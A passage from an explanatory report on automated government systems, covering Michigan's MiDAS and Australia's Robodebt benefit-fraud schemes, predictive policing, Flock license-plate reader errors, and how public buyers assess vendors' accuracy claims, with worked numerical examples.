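Compensation took much longer. The agency refunded about $20.8 million after the final review, a small sum beside the penalty fund, partly because it had never collected from many of the people it accused. In an interim review of cases with staff involvement, only 13% of the reversals led to a refund. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages over violations of this kind. A $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed in January 2024, an average of less than $7,000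 each. Individual officials did not have to pay, because a federal appeals court decided that the agency's supervisors had violated no "clearly established law", according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

MiDAS stayed in use for another eleven years, with staff making the fraud decisions. In 2023, the state hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised faster claims and help in "fighting fraud" in *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023). The new system, MiUI, went fully live on November 9, 2026. According to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026), state officials want it to automate routine work so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims. That division of labor is sensible if the software correctly identifies the complicated claims, but MiDAS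 treated an unanswered form as a simple case.

It is too early to know how accurate MiUI's fraud checks are, but Deloitte's record with other benefits systems gives some reason to watch them. In *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026) describe a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program, but lost months to a wrongful denial in 2025. They trace the denial to an error in the state's benefits system.

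### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits each fortnight, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office has a record of what each person earns in a year. Robodebt compared that yearly figure with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits. If the yearly figure looked too high, the system could spread the year's income evenly over all 26 fortnights and recalculate the benefit.

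Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights they claim benefit and correctly report no income. To keep the sums simple, let the benefit be A$600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.)

- Benefit received, and owed: 13 × A$600 = A$7,800.
- Averaged income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work.
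- Benefit due on an income of A$1,000: A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200.
- Alleged debt: 13 × (A$600 − A$200) = A$5,200.

The claimant reported everything correctly, yet averaging produces a debt of two thirds of the benefit. Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount all year, but people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year don't. It also works badly for students, because their academic year straddles two tax years. Peter Whiteford, who examined the practice for the later public inquiry, makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

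Averaging can also err in the claimant's favor. Under the invented rule, someone on benefit all year who alternates between earning A$2,000 and nothing is entitled to A$600 over two fortnights, but averaging allows only A$400. Someone who alternates between earning A$400 and nothing is entitled to A$1,100, and averaging allows A$1,200. A scheme that looks only for overpayments sends the first person a debt notice and takes no action on the second, so errors that might have cancelled out in the total all fell on claimants.

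Michigan had used the same shortcut, which CSG had recommended, and the court record contains a probable example. The agency found that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and had been overpaid $362 in each. Hardly anyone's hours are that regular. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency, however, so the case does not establish that she was innocent.

### Who had to prove what?

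Normally, an agency that says someone owes it money has to establish the debt. Before Robodebt, Australian officials treated a mismatch with tax data as a reason to investigate, and they could require employers to hand over pay records. Under Robodebt, the department asked claimants to explain the mismatch. Those who did not reply or could not find the records were given a debt based on averages. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to account for pay from jobs they had left up to five years earlier. The worker in the example would have had to find old payslips to show that the whole A$26,000 came from the first half of the year.

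An agency that accepts the lack of a satisfactory reply in place of evidence for each fortnight shifts the burden of proof to the accused. This can create errors even when every record in the database is correct.

Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to stay silent. Suppose an agency sends questionnaires to 1,000 people, 100 of whom have committed fraud. If half of each group fails to reply, the silent group contains 50 guilty people and 450 innocent ones. If the agency treats silence as guilt, only 10% of the people it accuses are guilty, the same as if it had picked people at random from the list. If the guilty are twice as likely to stay silent, at 80% against 40%, that share rises only to 18%. Sending questionnaires to old addresses and unused accounts makes silence even weaker evidence, because most of the people who don't reply never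 saw the questions.

Michigan's own review provides a rare measure of how much this rule mattered. CSG had advised the agency to average a person's wages when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible earnings information, so an employer's silence could count against the worker. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as a way to establish that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were slow to do. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of 6,872 reversals to this change. In those roughly 4,900 cases, the fraud finding depended on whether the worker or the agency bore the consequences of a missing payroll record. Some of the reversed findings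 may therefore have been correct, although the agency could no longer prove them and arguably never had.

### The advice of November 2014

Robodebt began as an idea in the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments. An internal paper from June 2014 set out the main features and did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, took legal advice, and in November 2014 its lawyers concluded that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian law journal LSJ. The royal commission that later investigated found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time.

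The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 indicated that no change in the law was needed. A pilot started that April. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, but the government continued it for three more years.

The government received further legal warnings while the scheme was running. In 2017 Terry Carney, a long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. An appeal would have put the question before a more senior panel and made it public. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions of this kind, so each ruling helped one claimant and the debt notices continued. In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, prepared advice for Social Services that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

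The inquiry's recommendations address both of these ways of avoiding an answer on the law. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the inquiry proposed that departments either finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why not, and that the tribunal publish significant first-level rulings. It also recommended that future budget proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. These rules would make it harder for officials to avoid receiving a legal answer, though they would not make the answer more correct.

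In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The same month, with the government's consent, the Federal Court declared one such debt invalid.

### What the royal commission found

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with social security law. Its head, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, wrote in her preface (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023) that she had expected to explain how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government practice, but was startled by how much else had gone wrong. She criticized the rush to launch, the lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal and how far officials would go to please ministers who wanted savings. She also found "dishonesty and collusion"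 to hide the lack of a legal basis.

The commission found that fraud in the welfare system was "miniscule" [sic], as the government's summary put it, despite what ministers had implied. A Robodebt notice normally alleged a debt, not a crime, but the belief that cheating was common made a large number of debts look plausible. Because fraud was rare, finding so many debts should have raised doubts. The commission also described the projected savings as unreal, which the government could have discovered before budgeting for them by testing the method on a sample of real payslips.

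The other finding is that outside checks failed. The ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the office that oversees government legal work and the tribunal did not present "any hindrance" to the scheme. There were many complaints and rulings, but everyone who received them was either unable or unwilling to stop it.

In 2020 the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologized that June, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary held by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The government refunded more than A$700 million, and a class action settlement added A$112 million in compensation. After the inquiry, the victims' lawyers went back to court, arguing that its evidence showed officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject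 to court approval.

After the Robodebt inquiry, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little information about how a debt had arisen, and that some decisions to suspend payments remained automatic.

### Would better review have been enough?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a system that did learn from data. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which benefit claims officials should examine, and having a nationality other than Dutch could raise a parent's score. The country's data protection authority later ruled this discriminatory. Officials saw that a claim had scored high but not why. Under the strict rules of the time, they could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution,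 and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The tax authority wronged tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since officials also pursued many families without it, through investigations of childcare agencies. MiDAS and Robodebt applied a bad rule to everyone it fitted. A risk score also affects who is suspected, so it can direct a harsh rule at some groups more than others, which nobody would notice from reading a single file.

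In all three countries, the agency pursued people who depended on it for income and had little money to fight back. It treated gaps in the paperwork as the claimant's fault, and it had financial or political reasons to recover a lot of money. MiDAS and Robodebt also relied on quarterly or yearly pay totals, which work well for collecting tax but are nearly useless for establishing what someone earned in one week. HMRC, the British tax authority, later had a similar problem when it used travel records to check Child Benefit claims.

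The remedies differ, however. Michigan could lawfully look for unemployment fraud, and it could have prevented most of the false findings by giving trained staff weekly wage records, time to contact the claimant and authority to depart from the logic trees. A Dutch official who carefully reviewed a high-scoring claim might still have had to reclaim the full amount, because the rules themselves were harsh.

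In Robodebt, review alone would have achieved almost nothing. An officer checking the A$5,200 debt in the example would have found the division and the recalculated benefit correct, but the debt would still have been unlawful. The only way to fix this was to find out what the person had earned in each fortnight, which was the work the scheme was meant to save.

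## Why did police departments buy crime predictions that few had checked?

When software wrongly predicts a burglary, officers pass a quiet street and nobody complains, whereas a benefit claimant can appeal a false fraud finding. A police department therefore learns how often its predictions fail only if it keeps count, and hardly any seem to have done so. The best-known product came from PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. For its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, asked 38 of the company's customers where officers had gone in response to the predictions. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a day or two of records. The others said they had none or could not release them.

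The product was based on the reasonable idea that crime clusters in certain places. A Seattle study cited by The Markup found that half of all reported incidents occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. The product was also cheap to try. The Markup reports that Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year and $15,500 for an extension, and that the US Justice Department gave at least 11 cities grants for predictive policing from 2009 onward. At those prices, a department would lose little money if the product failed, and a proper test could easily cost more than the subscription.

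### From crime reports to boxes on a map

The department's computers automatically send new crime reports to the company. The software uses the type, place and time of each crime. It divides the map into boxes about 500 feet (150 meters) on a side, ranks them by the chance of a chosen type of crime during the next shift, and marks the highest-ranked boxes, often about 20. Officers are supposed to spend their spare time on duty in the marked boxes, where the company expects their presence to deter offenders.

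Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the version that police tested in Los Angeles. It borrows from earthquake models, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The predicted crime rate λ in a box at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's steady background rate, which the software estimates from the past year's reports. Each earlier crime in the box, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary boost. One crime triggers θ follow-on crimes on average, and ω sets how fast the boost fades.

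Suppose a box averages one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01 a day, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary this morning doubles the rate to 0.02 a day, and half of that increase fades within a week. The box may be among the riskiest in town, but the chance of a burglary there during a 12-hour shift is only about 1%.

### Ten months of predictions in Plainfield

The Markup found PredPol's predictions for dozens of departments on an unsecured server. It compared those for Plainfield with the city's crime reports from February 25 to December 18, 2018. The software made 23,760 predictions in that time. The reporters kept 23,631 and excluded the 129 where a patrol had visited the predicted location, because an officer's presence might have prevented the crime and made a good prediction look wrong.

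Plainfield officials said even those 129 visits were coincidences, because they had never used the software to direct patrols. This made the city a nearly ideal place to test the predictions, because the software made them for ten months with hardly any interference from the police.

The Markup counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in that box during that shift. The reporters were generous about location, using boxes 600 feet wide, but fewer than 100 predictions were correct, which is less than half a percent. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults (32 of 5,722) and 0.1% for burglaries (out of about 10,000). Victims report fewer than half of crimes to the police, so some predictions counted as wrong may have been right, but even tripling the overall rate would leave it below 1.5%.

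"I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told the reporters. He suggested that the money could have gone to a summer mentoring program. On Geolitica's website, a retired Plainfield sergeant praised the software, describing a robbery 10 feet from a prediction and saying he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not know of the robbery. With 80 predictions a day, a crime would eventually happen near one of them even if the software didn't work.

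### Better than what?

A success rate (or precision) of half a percent doesn't prove that the forecasts were worthless, because the crimes being predicted were rare. The software made 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, barely one a day. If each of those crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would still have been only 1.4%. Shifts overlapped, so a crime could match two predictions, which puts the practical ceiling nearer 3%. A more useful test would compare the software with a cheaper method using the same number of boxes.

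An invented town has 300 burglaries a year, and its map is divided into 1,000 boxes. The police mark 20 boxes for each of the year's 730 shifts, which makes 14,600 predictions.

| How the police choose the 20 boxes | Burglaries in marked boxes | Share of all burglaries | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6 | 2% | 0.04% |
| An analyst's judgment | 24 | 8% | 0.16% |
| The 20 worst boxes last year | 30 | 10% | 0.21% |
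| Prediction software | 36 | 12% | 0.25% |

The software's predictions are wrong 99.75% of the time, but it is still the best of the four methods and six times better than chance. However, using last year's map costs almost nothing, and the software correctly predicts six more burglaries a year than the map does, which officers would still have to arrive in time to prevent.

The Markup judged that Geolitica did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but it didn't report how often random guesses would be right, which can be roughly estimated. The predictions covered about 360 locations. If all 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults happened in those locations, one picked at random for a single shift had about a 0.06% chance of being right, compared with 0.6% for the software. For burglaries, random picks would be right about 0.05% of the time, compared with 0.1% for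 the software.

The software was probably several times better than random guessing at predicting robberies and assaults, and perhaps twice as good at predicting burglaries. These estimates rest on just 20 robberies and assaults and 8 burglaries, and the reporters' enlarged boxes overlapped, which helped the software. The software would still have been of little use to a patrol officer, who would have had to visit nearly 180 boxes for each correct prediction of a robbery or assault.

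Plainfield most needed to compare the predictions with a plain map of past crimes. Anyone could still do this, because The Markup published its data and code. They could draw a map from the crimes in the early months and score it on the later ones.

### The vendor's best evidence

Geolitica did not respond to the Plainfield findings. An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo had found that its software disproportionately sent patrols to Black, Latino and low-income neighborhoods. In 2021 the company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the reporters' data "incomplete" and "erroneous", though the company accepted that the predictions appeared to be its own. He said the software mirrored reported crime and helped protect the people most at risk. He also offered to let the reporters use the software for free on public crime data if they would analyze that instead, but they declined.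 When police in Elgin, Illinois, raised doubts, the company warned them that the product might not work well where there was little crime. Low crime may be part of what went wrong in Plainfield.

The strongest evidence for the product is the trial by Mohler and colleagues in three Los Angeles police divisions and two in Kent, England. Two of the paper's seven authors co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board, as the paper discloses. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial. These interests are a reason to read the results closely, but the trial was much better designed than anything most customers attempted.

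Each day an analyst and the algorithm separately marked boxes for the same shifts. In Los Angeles a random draw decided which map officers received, and the officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. In the Southwest division, the researchers tested each method on days when officers had the other map, so that patrols would not affect the results. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. The analyst's contained 2.1%, and random boxes would have contained 1.0%. Boxes based on a plain map of the past seven days' crimes contained 2.9%.

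These figures are shares of crimes, whereas The Markup's headline figure is a share of predictions. In Southwest, 46 crimes fell in about 4,680 boxes, so at most about 1% of the boxes contained a crime, even in the trial that made the product well known. Geolitica's boxes in Plainfield contained 10% of the crimes they were meant to predict, more than double the share in Southwest, partly because they covered more of a small city.

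The algorithm's lead over the analysts is fairly convincing, since it also appeared in both Kent divisions. But the analysts were easy to beat, since none did significantly better than the seven-day map. The algorithm used a year of reports, but the trial did not test it against a map of the whole past year's crime, which would have been harder to beat. On average, 97% of its boxes in Southwest were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later, so many of them marked persistent trouble spots that a yearly map would probably also show. The paper cites earlier studies in which statistical models beat ordinary hotspot maps on past data.

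### Did crime fall?

The trial's most quoted result is a 7.4% reduction in crime. The researchers compared the time officers spent in marked boxes each day with the number of crimes in the whole division. On days when officers had the algorithm's map, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of an expected 58. The estimated effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

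The trial is decent evidence that the algorithm predicted more crime than the analysts did, but not that it prevented more. Officers went to the boxes when they had time, and they have less time on busy days, so quiet days may at least partly explain the extra patrols. The gap between the two estimates, about half a crime per 1,000 minutes, is also smaller than its standard error of about 0.67 (roughly how far chance alone would typically move it).

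The researchers did randomize the choice of map, and a simple comparison shows almost no difference in crime between the two. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's.

CrimeSolutions, a Justice Department website that summarizes research on crime programs, describes the 7.4% as a reduction "compared with patrols based on crime analyst predictions". In the paper, the 7.4% is a reduction compared with no patrols in the boxes. A police chief who relied on the summary would overestimate what the software adds to existing practice.

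*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes another field experiment, published in 2014, that found no fall in property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing. The method may have failed, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect, and some districts did not carry out the program properly.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police tried to predict who would be involved in shootings. Saunders and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, evaluated the first version of the prediction model. It scored each person who had been arrested by counting how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims who had been arrested with one of those associates. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List and asked district commanders to take preventive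 action, but gave them almost no guidance on what to do.

Over the following year, 3 of Chicago's 405 homicide victims came from the list. This means 0.7% of the people on the list were killed, compared with about 0.4% of the 17,754 other arrestees who had at least one link to a victim. The complex score was about twice as good as simply picking anyone with a link, but the difference amounts to one or two deaths.

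The list was meant partly to protect likely victims, but being on it did not measurably change anyone's chance of being killed or shot. It did make people nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on the list, though only nine people on the list were arrested for one. The police department said this was because officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting.

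It had also grown to include scores for 399,412 people by July 2018, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The department scored everyone arrested in a four-year period, convicted or not, but left out gunshot victims it had never arrested. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the figure in the department's own data was 16%. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019.

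When RAND published its evaluation, the department announced that it was already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. The developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people in a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a big improvement if an outside test confirmed it. Revising a weak model is sensible, but a department that always replaces its model before the results arrive can dismiss every bad result as out of date. Chicago ended the program, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants, in November 2019.

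### When patrols create the data

Los Angeles police had used PredPol since 2011 and were getting it free when the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General tried to establish whether it worked (*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, 2019). Two computer systems recorded how long officers spent in the boxes where PredPol predicted crime, and their annual totals were far apart. In one area they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours, and in another 9 and 373 hours. About 74% of visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, and the most visited box contained a police building. The inspector general could not draw conclusions about the program's effect on crime, and found that the department did not appear to compile regular reports on it.

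Patrols can change the crime data used to judge them, so better records of visits would not have been enough. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a year. Residents report 5 in each, and officers find another 20 wherever they patrol. If last year's records happen to show one more offense in the east, the software sends the patrols there. The next records show 25 offenses in the east and 5 in the west. The choice now looks justified and the software's precision goes up, even though both districts have the same number of offenses.

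The risk is greater for offenses that police discover themselves, such as drug crimes, than for burglaries, which victims usually report whether or not patrols are nearby. PredPol advised customers not to predict drug crimes for this reason, but The Markup found four places that did. Operation LASER, a separate Los Angeles program that ranked suspected offenders by points, had a similar problem. It gave one point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years, which officials described as a recorded interview about an incident involving a gun. An encounter with the police could therefore raise a person's score, which encouraged officers to seek that person out again.

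PredPol's founders acknowledged the feedback problem in a 2018 paper, but how much it distorted real predictions is unclear. Across 11 departments, The Markup found that arrest rates in the places the software marked were the same on days with and without a prediction. According to the Los Angeles inspector general's summary, a follow-up to the Los Angeles trial found more arrests in the algorithm's boxes, apparently because crime rates there were higher. The follow-up found no significant change in the share of minority residents among those arrested. Predictions that officers ignored, as in Plainfield, could not create a feedback loop.

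Patrols that deter crime distort the count in the opposite direction by making correct predictions look wrong. A department could deal with both problems by leaving a random selection of marked boxes unpatrolled and comparing what victims report there with what they report in the patrolled boxes.

Some customers grew doubtful even without such a test. A police lieutenant in Milpitas, California, evaluated PredPol a year after the department signed up. The lieutenant called it "time consuming and impractical" and found no evidence that it significantly lowered crime. By late 2021 only 15 of the 38 departments were still customers, and two of those were paying for software they no longer used.

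### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was based, banned predictive policing the same year. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, planned to shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detection, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software. But SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the code that predicted crimes.

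Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using AI to assess someone's risk of offending based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban covers predictions about people, so it does not stop police from using software like PredPol, which predicts where crime will happen. In August 2025, the British government announced funding for an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030.

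The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, still describes predictive policing as one of the most debated U.S. policing strategies. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies it, told The Markup in 2021 that large technology companies would build predictions into broader data products and stop calling them predictive policing. That would make the predictions harder for outsiders to test.

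A current US program uses much more personal data than PredPol did. Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and other records, then pass names of interest to local police, who pull drivers over without suspecting them of any specific crime. 404 Media uncovered the practice in a report that Techdirt's *predictive policing* page summarized in September 2026. People who never learn what flagged them can hardly dispute it, as with Rite Aid's undisclosed cameras.

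## Why do buyers accept a vendor's word on accuracy?

Before a sale, the vendor holds most of the evidence about how well a product works. It has the test data and the complaints of earlier customers, and can withhold both as trade secrets. Plainfield's police, for example, could have checked the crime predictions against their own records, but only after paying for the predictions. Agencies may learn little even after they buy. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as what data the systems were trained on.

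Even an honest vendor may not know what share of flags will be right in a particular city, because that depends partly on the buyer's own population and records.

### Plate readers in Roseville

A license-plate reader is a camera with software that turns a picture of a plate into text and checks the text against a list of wanted vehicles, which police call a hot list. A match sends officers an alert. Flock Safety is the leading American supplier.

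Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) describes a police analysis from Roseville, California, that Business Insider obtained. Flock sent the department 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024 about vehicles listed as stolen or used in a felony, and the police found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them, or about 1,010. Several articles in 2026 reported that Flock's cameras had misread plates 71% of the time, including *Rules Of The Road*, a commentary by the business research firm Forrester on the risks of buying AI from other companies. The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all the plates that passed the cameras, although Techdirt's headline could give that impression.

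Flock says its cameras correctly read more than 96% of license plate characters in optimal conditions. Forrester contrasts this with the 71%, but the two figures count different things. A standard California plate has seven characters, so if each has an independent 96% chance of being read correctly, the whole plate is read correctly about 75% of the time (0.96⁷).

Other figures attributed to the company are higher. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns on civil liberties, reports a claim that the cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, reports a claim of 99% accuracy. Both figures could describe the same performance, since 99% accuracy per character works out to 93% per plate. A buyer can't tell without knowing whether each percentage is per character or per plate.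 Flock has made unsupported or inconsistent statistical claims before, according to CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year*.

Suppose a city's cameras read a million plates, 100 of them on wanted vehicles. Even if the cameras read 93% of plates correctly, 71% of their alerts can be wrong.

- Correct alerts: 93% of 100, which is 93.
- Misread plates: 7% of a million, which is about 70,000.
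- False alerts, if one misread in 300 happens to spell a plate on the hot list: about 233.
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 233 out of 326, or 71%.

The one in 300 figure was invented to reproduce Roseville's result, so the example shows only that both percentages could be true. Nobody can work out from the alerts alone how often Roseville's cameras misread plates. The example also gives context for the Institute for Justice's calculation that Flock's cameras make well over a billion misreadings a month, out of 20 billion readings. Nearly all of those misreadings would match no wanted vehicle and set off no alert.

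Flock attributed part of the problem to a "particularly unique deployment" that the city had requested. Roseville photographs only the backs of vehicles, to avoid capturing faces. Flock said the city also had older hardware and had placed its cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that an accuracy figure for optimal conditions was of little use to Roseville. Flock says performance there has since improved significantly, which the police dispute. Carscoops (2026) reports that the police still use the cameras, citing their value in solving crimes. According to Techdirt, the misreads have not led to any stops or wrongful arrests, because officers must check the plate themselves.

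Some false alerts result from what police ask for. According to an explanation quoted in Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, police want an alert even when only some of the characters match, because they may have only part of a plate. Officers are then supposed to compare the full plate with the one they are looking for. Partial matching catches more wanted vehicles but also produces more false alerts, as a lower threshold does in facial recognition.

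The emails that Business Insider obtained suggest that Flock did not fully know how its product was performing. The Roseville police had complained that the cameras were not recording some cars at all. A product manager replied that Flock was building a way to detect such failures, so that "we do not need to rely on customers to tell us."

Even a perfect plate reader would produce false alerts if its hot list were out of date. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), alerts from cameras inside Los Angeles police cars led to the recovery of 337 stolen vehicles in August and September 2025. In another 161 cases, the software read the plate correctly but the vehicle turned out not to be stolen. Another company, Axon, supplied these cameras. Testing its software could not have revealed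 the problem, because the lists came from police and state databases.

The department could not easily have measured this itself. Its software let officers record one outcome per alert and entered "no action taken" if they chose nothing. That was the recorded outcome for 4,575 of the 5,911 plates that set off alerts, and the data don't distinguish officers who ignored an alert from those who forgot to fill in the form.

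### What vendors tell public buyers

Buyers can narrow the gap by asking vendors to describe their products in writing. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, uses a form with 23 open-ended questions called the AI FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues examined the 39 completed forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers who specialize in evaluating AI scored how much each form disclosed, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

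The reviewers gave 16 of the 39 vendors the top score for explaining their product's intended use and limits. But they gave 22 the lowest score for describing the training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a number.

Where vendors did give numbers, the reviewers usually couldn't interpret them. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but didn't describe the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so nobody could repeat them or compare two products on the same data. Asked about performance, another vendor cited a 70 to 90% reduction in report-writing time, which a buyer would want to know but which doesn't measure whether the reports are correct.

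A vendor with a low score disclosed little, but its product may still be good. The forms also covered tools such as permit reviewers and chatbots for residents, whose errors mostly do less damage than a fraud detector's. The study is still strong evidence that a buyer couldn't use the paperwork to tell a good product from a bad one, since even specialists couldn't.

Several vendors said little because they worried that competitors could get their answers through public records laws. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge." That is a fair reason to withhold the methods, but a vendor could publish its error rates and describe the test data without revealing how the software works. Other vendors build their products on larger companies' models and can't find out what data those models were trained on, but they could still test the finished product.

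Public officials do not always press vendors for more information. "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works," said a finance specialist at a small city, who mainly wanted to know how a product would solve the problem. The coalition's review mostly checks that vendors have answered the questions, not that the answers are accurate. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation with a vendor, not as the only basis for certifying a product.

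### What a buyer can fix without seeing the model

A buyer that discovers a problem after the purchase usually cannot change the software. Many colleges, for instance, buy early warning systems that score students on their risk of dropping out, so that advisers can contact those with the highest risk. The college sees the scores, but the contract typically denies it access to the model that produces them. If the scores are unfair to one group of students, the college can do little except adjust the scores.

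McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested how much such adjustments achieve. They used a research version of an early warning system and 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They tried six correction methods under the restrictions a customer would face, without opening or retraining the model. Five methods used the model's scores, students' demographic groups and, where necessary, known outcomes. The sixth also used the college's own data to build a substitute model.

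The corrections moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them helped groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used group size to decide which groups were disadvantaged. Small, marginalized groups remained poorly served. The fairness figures on a college's dashboard can then improve while the mistakes that students experience stay the same or get worse, which the researchers call "fairness theatre" without accusing anyone of deliberate deception.

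Suppose a model gives 100 students the same 30% chance of dropping out, and its scores are right on average, so 30 of them will drop out. The college can flag all 100 and contact 70 who would have stayed, or flag none and miss the 30 who need help. No cutoff can separate the 30 from the 70, because they all have the same score. Setting different cutoffs for different groups lets the college choose who is affected by these mistakes. But if groups drop out at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same thing for every group cannot also have equal error rates for every group.

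The study covers one college and only simulates a vendor's restrictions, so other systems may respond better. But the researchers could measure the mistakes using only the scores and the college's records of who had finished, and a buyer can do the same without access to the model. By the time it does, it may be locked into a contract, so it needs to ask for evidence before it signs.

### Purchases that skip review

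In a formal public purchase, an agency publishes its requirements, vendors compete, and officials compare the bids. Even this process may overlook accuracy. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, a conceptual paper with no new data, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) argue that standard checks cover cost, the vendor's stability and whether it fulfills the contract, but not where a model's training data came from or whether anyone can explain its output. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities. They also concluded that long-standing purchasing practices shape how cities govern AI.

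Many AI systems never go through a formal procurement process. Procurement law typically lets small purchases skip competitive bidding, and employees can buy cheap AI tools with a government purchasing card, according to Tech Policy Press. Price is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. Plainfield's crime predictions were cheap, and the PredPol software in Los Angeles, which could send patrols to the same streets every day, was priced at only $50,000, according to a 2025 presentation by Johnson and colleagues.

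The Los Angeles police acquired much of their plate-reading system by other routes.

| Cameras | How the department got them |
|---|---|
| About 1,500 in police cars | Added to an existing contract with Axon, which also supplies body cameras and Tasers |
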